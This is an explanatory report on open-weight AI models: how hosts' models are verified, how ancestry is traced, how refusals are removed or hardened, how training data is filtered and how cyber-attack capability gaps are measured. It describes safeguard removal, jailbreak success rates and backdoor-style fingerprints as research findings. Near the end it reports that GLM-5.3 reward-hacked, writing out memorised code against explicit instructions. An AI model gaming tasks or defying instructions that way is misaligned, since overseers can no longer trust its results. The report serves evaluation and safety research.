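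Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier along with Kimi K2.6. It checks that the host enforces the right settings, then tests image handling, long mathematics problems, tool use and programming. The mathematics problems are long because short ones can hide memory bugs and damage from quantisation. A complete run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. An earlier version, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, replays Moonshot's prompts and compares the host's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

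Such tests can help honest hosts find mistakes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's service, which made thousands of tool calls without a formatting error. The same model running on vLLM did far worse at first. After OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss also performed inconsistently across hosts, the programmer Simon Willison called for a standard test suite in August 2025. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* now gives hosts a compatibility test and the scripts for several benchmarks.

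Published tests are poor protection against fraud, because a host that recognises the questions can send them to the genuine model. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is grading competitors against its own product. Customers can avoid both problems by running a statistical test on their own prompts, if they can get answers from a trusted copy of the model.

### Proving which model produced an answer

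A host that cooperates can provide stronger evidence. If the host and a checker use the same weights, order of arithmetic and seed (the number that determines the model's random choices), they should get identical answers, and a single different token would reveal a change. As with spot checks of training, a small random sample is enough to expose frequent cheating. If a host substitutes another model for 10% of requests, 50 rechecked requests have a 99.5% chance of including a substitution. The statistical comparison of "yes" rates needed tens of thousands of answers to detect the same problem.

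The main drawback of making answers reproducible is that they take longer to produce. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers to its repeated request were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) look for a way to verify answers that tolerates small numerical differences, so hosts could keep their faster software.

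Hardware attestation lets someone check which model a host is running without repeating any of the host's work. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer and can sign a statement of which software and weights they have loaded. A customer could compare the hash of the weights in that statement with the hash the developer published. The host needs suitable hardware, somebody has to inspect the serving software, and everyone has to trust the chip maker. A host that quantises the model would also have to publish the hash of its own version, which would at least make the quantisation public.

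A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The host produces a short mathematical proof that particular weights gave a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it is slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes for one prediction by a small image classifier. By 2024, the zkLLM system could prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, which is still far too slow for a chat service.

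### Tracing a model's ancestry

Anyone who has the weights of two models with the same design can compare them, commonly by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. One expert tensor in GLM-5.2 has 12.6 million weights, so if unrelated tensors behave like random numbers, their similarity will typically be within about 1/√12,600,000, or 0.0003, of zero. Fine-tuning that moves each weight by 1% of its size leaves a similarity of about 0.99995. Even averaging the tensor with an unrelated one of equal magnitude, a crude form of merging, leaves about 0.71, which unrelated tensors would practically never reach by chance.

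A publisher can hide a model's source from the simple version of this comparison by reordering the 2,048 internal units in each expert. Using the same new order in all three of an expert's tensors moves nearly every weight but doesn't change the expert's output. An examiner then has to match up the units before comparing the weights.

Comparing weights directly also fails to detect distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. The new model can start from random weights, so its weights need not resemble the original's.

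In July 2025, a group called HonestAGI used a weaker kind of weight comparison to allege that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the weights varied in the attention part of each layer, which relates the tokens in a text to each other. It found that the pattern across layers had a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had further trained another company's model. The correlation is a reason to investigate, but the method reduces millions of weights per layer to a few summary figures, and models with similar designs might share such a pattern without a common origin. A match between individual weights would be much stronger evidence of copying.

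A developer can prepare for such disputes by embedding a fingerprint, in effect a harmless backdoor. Before release, it trains the model to give odd answers to a few secret prompts. If there were five prompts and an unrelated model had a one in 1,000 chance of giving each expected answer, it would give all five about once in 10<sup>15</sup> tries. The backdoor experiments described earlier suggest that a fingerprint can survive fine-tuning but may fade with enough further training. It would probably not survive distillation, because the new model's training examples would not include the secret prompts. The developer also has to reveal the prompts to prove its case, and the next copier can then filter them out.

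When the weights are secret, only the models' behaviour can be compared. The tests for hosted services are too strict for tracing a model's ancestry. Gao and colleagues' test detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after a single pass through the data, so it would report many derivatives as different models. The distance between two models' answers is more useful than a verdict of "same" or "different". Wang and colleagues found that three Hermes models, which share a fine-tuning recipe but started from different models, each stayed closer to their starting model than to one another. But models of different designs trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also tended to resemble each other. Similar behaviour can therefore come from shared weights or shared training data, and neither study measured how often judging ancestry by these distances leads to the wrong conclusion.

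| Method | What it needs | After fine-tuning | After merging | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Both sets of weights | Strong match | Weaker match | No match |
| Embedded fingerprint | Preparation before release | Often survives, may fade | May weaken | Probably lost |
| Comparing behaviour | Answers from both models | Often still resembles the source | May resemble several sources | May resemble the teacher |

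The American company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a model that it started from. Its answers closely resemble those of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B. In Parikh's test, each model's answers were closest to the other's, and the next candidate fitted Palmyra's answers worse by a factor of about ten per question. An earlier study by Bruckner, using different questions, found the two models' answers about as similar as two halves of one model's own answers.

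It is not unusual for a company to build on someone else's weights, and Writer has said that Palmyra X5's successor, Palmyra X6, is based on GLM-5.2. But Parikh does not claim that Palmyra X5 is derived from Qwen, and training on Qwen's outputs could also have produced the similarity. Someone with access to Palmyra X5's weights could probably tell which happened.

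## Can safeguards survive once anyone can modify the weights?

Some safeguards survive publication, but none has proved dependable. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better, and in small models it has withstood far more retraining than other methods. However, the main experiment covered only biology, and filtering probably works less well for cyber security.

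### What a developer gives up on release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the safeguards that developers permanently lose by publishing weights.

| Safeguard | What the developer of a closed model can do | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Look for signs of misuse in customers' requests | Lost for private copies |
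| Classifiers | Run separate models that block harmful requests and answers | Lost unless whoever runs the copy adds them |
| Access rules and bans | Require registration and close abusive accounts | Lost |
| Updates | Fix a weakness for every user at once | A new version is possible, but old copies still work |
| Withdrawal | Take the model offline | Lost |
| Trained refusals | Train the model to decline harmful requests | Included in the weights, but removable |

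A developer or hosting company can still monitor and screen requests on its own service, but criminals can avoid this by running their own copy. Publishing the weights also ends any limits on who can use the model. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for only two weeks before it released the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

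Users can also weaken refusals by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which people damaged a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose. Standard tests often fail to detect the damage.

The refusals in recent open-weight models have been weak. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of hacking ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but too inconsistently to obstruct the testers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's centre for testing AI models, rates the model's safeguards and security as mixed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested its successor for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards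 on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks, so its comparison needs some support from other sources. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, provides some. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no general method of defeating them for less than about $14,000. But Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, and the costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. All four are closed models, so keeping the weights private makes strong safeguards possible but does not guarantee them.

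### Rehearsing the attack during training

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard inside a model survives deliberate changes to the weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to increase it by simulating attacks during training. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats four steps:

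1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the safeguard held up in the copy.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the safeguard would have held up better.
4. Adjust them also to preserve the model's abilities on harmless subjects.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

a · L<sub>safeguard</sub>(attack(θ)) + b · L<sub>general</sub>(θ)

averaged over many simulated attacks. Here attack(θ) means the weights after an attack. The first L is large if the safeguard has failed, the second is large if general ability has suffered, and a and b set the balance between them. The second term is essential because a developer could make a model perfectly tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with noise.

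Computing exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of an attack may be impractical, so TAR treats the attacker's changes as a fixed amount added to the original weights and calculates how to improve the resulting weights.

The choice of L<sub>safeguard</sub> mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the simulated attacker's errors as large as possible, but the model learned to produce huge errors in the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They then rewarded the model for leaving the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next token in dangerous text, and the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout its run.

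TAR's developers tested the finished models against up to 26 attackers, including many that differed from those used in training. The tests covered refusals and knowledge of biology, chemistry and cyber security. TAR resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, each an adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples, whereas ordinary refusals had failed after a handful.

Other researchers got worse results. Qi and colleagues warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that claims of durability depend on how researchers test them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qi's group and, later, Che and colleagues found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly. TAR also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

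Testing conditions matter because a safeguard can pass a single test and still be likely to fail under repeated attempts. Suppose one in 20 possible versions of an attack defeats a safeguard. A researcher who tries one version has a 95% chance of finding that the safeguard holds. An attacker who tries 40 has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>) of finding one that works.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) carried out this kind of search on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights. Other researchers had specially hardened five of the models, one of them with TAR. The team tried nine kinds of attack on each model, with 40 settings for each kind. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a damaged model may agree to a harmful request and then give useless help. At least one attack on every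 model scored above 0.74, on a scale from 0 (refuses or gives no useful answer) to 1 (complies fully and convincingly).

Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best withstand several hundred. Even an increase from a handful of steps to several hundred would make little practical difference because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more.

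### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to use dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights, which is probably why a little fine-tuning can get the model to use it again. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text about potential biological threats from the data before training.

The researchers screened the training text in two stages. A language model compiled a list of specialist terms from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. A program then searched the training data for these terms and approved the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two. A small classifier, trained to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology, could then assess the rest and approve those it classed as harmless. The screening took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

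The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered data. For the strictest version, they deleted every document the word list caught, about one in 12, without using the classifier. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage of training, which roughly halved the deletions in that stage.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% on this test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On tests of reading,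 common sense and subjects other than biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still scored low after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the earlier methods had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a dangerous subject.

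In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is still a small obstacle. That many steps used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the models' original training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues concede this but argue that good training text may be harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP tests and their accompanying data cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That might stop a lone criminal but would hardly stop a government. The 10,000-step figure comes from the method's developers, and outside testers have overturned such figures before. However, the developers' attacks were larger than those in any comparable study they found, and they published the models so that others can try stronger attacks.

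Filtering training data fails when the user supplies the missing information. In a test of 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text with a search tool could also read it without a model's help. This is fair for a single fact, but less reassuring for a model that can find and combine many sources by itself. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, described below, web browsing contributed substantially to biology scores.

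It is also uncertain how well filtering works for larger models. The models in this experiment were deliberately modest and had no chatbot training, and the researchers measured only their ability to answer questions. A larger training dataset contains more dangerous documents, so a filter that misses 1% of them will let more through. In their backdoor experiments, Souly and colleagues found that a roughly constant number of documents was enough to teach a model a simple behaviour, however much other text it learned from. If something similar holds for scientific knowledge, filters will have to become more accurate as datasets grow.

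OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering has little effect. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related text in the training data for gpt-oss. The model performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full sets. This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can easily learn a fact from half of the documents that mention it.

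Adding false information did not help. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixed these versions into the training data. This seemed to slow later relearning slightly but often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught the models how biology questions tend to work.

Filtering also seems unsuited to changing a model's general behaviour, such as its willingness to cause harm. When other researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning a laboratory technique because that requires specific documents, whereas almost any text can teach it to be rude or to comply with a bad request.

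### Testing the worst case before release

If attackers can remove safeguards, a developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without them. Many developers have reported only how often the released version refuses harmful requests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed.

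In August 2025, OpenAI published such a test for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two new open-weight models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyber security, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

Under OpenAI's own safety rules, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals without reducing its general abilities, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in each field.

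| | Biology version | Cyber security version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Biology problems, with web browsing | 264 hacking-competition challenges, with a command line and web browsing |
| Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests, worse on the rest | Equal or worse on every test |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |
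| Remaining weakness | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Planning and persistence in long tasks |

The non-profit SecureBio helped run four more biology tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss also stayed below High in both fields, even after training with OpenAI's best methods. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore expected the release to add little risk and went ahead.

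OpenAI's test is much better than counting refusals, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. They did fail. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without refusals appeared after the release. But the test can only show what OpenAI's team managed to achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, and that more elaborate tools or further training on the biology text OpenAI had filtered out might have produced a more capable model. Attackers can also keep using the same weights for years, with training methods and tools that did not exist when OpenAI ran its test.

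The second question, about marginal risk, has a different weakness because small increases can add up. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the best one before it. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the best score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. The High threshold provides an absolute test for gpt-oss, but the model may not have been far below it. In July 2025, OpenAI had treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution.

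Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI relied on its own rules and had no outside oversight. OpenAI consulted outside experts, but it set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests. A developer that tests carefully and holds a model back therefore does little for public safety if a competitor soon publishes an equally capable one.

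### Why filtering may suit biology better than cyber security

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering only for biology, so the evidence that it would work less well for cyber security is indirect. Some of the best comes from the gpt-oss tests, because OpenAI trained the same model in both fields. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, which suggests that the model had lacked information. In cyber security, browsing turned up something useful in only 4% of attempts, and the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. Filtering out documents about hacking would not have changed those weaknesses, which developers work hard to fix because they also make a model worse at ordinary programming.

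Z.ai's latest model, GLM-5.3, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to later training, according to 钛媒体's *实测GLM-5.3*, a review in the Chinese technology press. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding security flaws. Filtering the original training text would not have removed skills the model learned through practice, although it might have given the model less to build on.

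Training data is also easier to produce for hacking than for biology. A computer can check within seconds whether an attempted break-in worked, so an attacker can generate training examples automatically. Checking a biological procedure may require a laboratory, trained staff and weeks of work. So the shortage of good training data that O'Brien and colleagues hope will slow attackers is probably less of an obstacle for hackers.

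In biology, the main way around filtering is to supply information in the prompt. This is a normal part of security work, because a person looking for flaws in a program usually gives the model the program's code. The model then needs to reason about that code more than recall facts.

Filtering could still remove some specialised knowledge, such as published accounts of past attacks. TAR's developers tried to suppress cyber security knowledge too, but they measured it with multiple-choice questions, which are a poor test of whether a model can break into a computer. Removing more would hinder defenders, who need to find the same flaws in order to fix them. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders as well as attackers. Almost every organisation needs secure software, whereas few need detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more infectious.

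A developer could instead leave out training on cybersecurity tasks, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power could add it later. How much this protects against misuse depends on the model. Training on OpenAI's 264 challenges barely improved gpt-oss, which was poor at long tasks of any kind. Z.ai got better results with a newer, more capable model, probably with much more training. As base models improve at ordinary programming, attackers will probably need less extra training to turn them into capable hacking tools.

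## How capable are the models that anyone can download?

The best open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier, according to most estimates made in 2026. In cyber security, GLM-5.3, released in August, nearly matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release in April for fear of misuse. There is much less evidence on biology.

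### Counting the gap in months

Testers measure the capability gap between open and closed models by giving both the same tasks. They find the earliest closed model that scored as well as the best open one, then count the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so if the earliest closed model to match its score came out that February, the gap is four months.

Usually no closed model has exactly the same score as the open model, so the estimated gap depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Suppose the best closed models scored 40 in January, 50 in April and 80 in July, and an open model released in August scores 75. The gap is four months if measured from the April model, which it has overtaken, but one month if measured from the July model, the first to beat it. The estimate is least certain after a sudden jump in closed models' scores, and AISI saw some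 of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

CAISI combines results from several tests on one scale, on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model d points higher has a chance of

p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

which is 76% for 200 points and 91% for 400. The scale lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, but the result still depends on which tests go into it. CAISI's scores from July 2026 show how much:

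| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported bugs | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| SMT 2025: school mathematics contest | 97.8% | 95.7% | 95.0% |

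On the last two tests alone, there would appear to be no gap, because all three models score near the top of the scale. Public tests can also overstate the ability of a model that was trained on the questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote.

### When a test misses what a model can do

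A tester also has to bring out the model's full ability, and a small mistake in the setup can reverse the result. This happened to Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2026, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The institute used ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model writes an attack and submits it to a grading tool, which runs the attack and awards up to 16 points based on how much control the attack gains. Full marks require arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any program.

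In the first round, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's step-by-step reasoning, such as whether it sent earlier reasoning back to the model. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 3.37, compared with 5.22 for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of attack on eight tasks, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. The institute does not know which of the three changes raised the scores.

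Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 on the same test was about 9.8 points, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts and the Japanese institute allowed one. Attackers could also afford to try repeatedly, at an estimated $16.57 per task. A low score is therefore weaker evidence about an open-weight model than a high score, since someone may later find a setup that works better.

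### Which closed models count

The gap looks smaller if testers compare open models only with publicly available closed ones. From April 2026, Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations. In July, OpenAI was testing the unreleased research model that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Outsiders can't test such models unless the developer gives them access, so published gaps probably understate how far ahead the leading companies are.

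For someone planning a crime, the gap may be smaller than the published figure. CAISI measured the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards turned off, but the public versions have them on. If the closed services block an attacker, an open-weight model may be the most capable one available to them.

### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways. The first used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. AISI rates 18 of the tasks as suitable for people with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 for people with about one to three years' experience, 19 for those with three to ten years, and eight for those with at least ten. Each model had five attempts per task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

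At every level of difficulty on these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models matched the same competitors when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens.

The second test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older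 and was not among the leading models even when it was released.

AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on these results. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use:

| | Cost of one full run on the range | Average cost per task that both models solved every time |
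|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |

The last column shows AISI's comparisons of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and of DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, which cover different tasks. The figures use each developer's advertised prices, although AISI didn't run the open-weight models on their developers' own services. DeepSeek V4-Pro's run on the range was cheap, but the model made little progress.

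AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. A model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may be bad at keeping a long plan going, and the test doesn't show which. The simulated network had no defenders or security software, and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It warned that the results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

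### Why other estimates differ

CAISI agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. It rated the model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By CAISI's measure, then, GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability than in cyber security.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has usually found the opposite. Its main index merges many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the overall gap on this index had averaged four months since January. That was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also has a separate index for cyber security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

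| Date of estimate | Source | Open-weight model | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber security | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber security | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| September 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber security | About 4 months |
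| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber security | 6–7 months |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 may be closer than they look. If counted back from the model's release in August, CAISI's figure, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), leads to April, when Mythos Preview appeared. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described GLM-5.3 as level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which would be March or April if counted back from October. If Epoch did count from October, the two groups agree about the model and differ mainly in the date they counted from.

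A delay between launching a model and publishing its weights makes the gap similarly ambiguous. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October 2026 and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds its performance comparable to that of a closed model from June. The gap is four months if measured to the launch, but five if measured to the date when anyone could download the model.

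It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. On a test of whether models can reason about photographs of half-built furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind in September. AISI found a narrower gap in cyber security in July, but by December it judged that the gap had "broadly held". Open-weight and closed models are both improving, so even if the gap stays constant, the models anyone can download become more capable every few months.

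### From partial attacks to complete ones

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading closed models. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate its success rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to over 40%. But it shows that the model could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself, once someone had given it a way in.

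Kimi K3 was much weaker at ExploitBench. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison, and did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. The news site The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain this weak result. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, the training data would have included few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's classifiers block requests for them. That would fit with Kimi K3's better results on general tests, but it is a guess about how Moonshot trained the model.

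Even if the guess is right, the weakness did not protect anyone for long. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 directly on cyber tasks and published its weights about a month after Kimi K3's. In the Japanese institute's corrected test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 flaws with one attempt at each.

Anthropic's own test had similar results. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. By the formula used earlier to compare a hosted service with the original, a tester would need about 4,400 attempts with each model to reliably detect a difference that small. The figures are therefore better evidence that the models performed similarly than that Mythos Preview was better.

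GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models on longer attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, the model moved from one compromised program to other machines on the network and repaired its own scripts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but these were not identical to those given to GLM-5.3.

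### Memorised answers

Irregular also hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, reconstructing the original code from memory helped the model, since a difference between the original and the altered version can reveal where the flaw is. This broke no rules, and closed models do it too. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to write out remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers.

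Irregular calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model gets the expected result by bypassing a condition of the task. The finding weakens tests of whether a model can discover flaws in well-known software. It has less bearing on the 13 attack scenarios, which were a different test. The ExploitBench results are also open to doubt, because the flaws it uses are public and GLM-5.3 may have seen descriptions of them, or finished attacks, during training. The Japanese institute points out that its results do not show that the model can find unknown flaws. They also come from V8 running alone, without the other protections of a complete browser.

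An attack the model has memorised is as useful to a criminal as a new one, provided it works on the target. Memorisation is a bigger problem when predicting how well the model will attack software it has never seen.

### How far to trust the testers

Most of the organisations that tested GLM-5.3 had something to gain from the result. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, citing the danger of such models spreading, so evidence that GLM-5.3 is dangerous supports its case. But reporting that a cheaper rival nearly equals its own model hardly helps Anthropic commercially. Irregular is an AI security company, and alarming findings may bring it customers. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Z.ai wants its model to look capable. Axios reports that Z.ai claims a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which would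 put the model ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.

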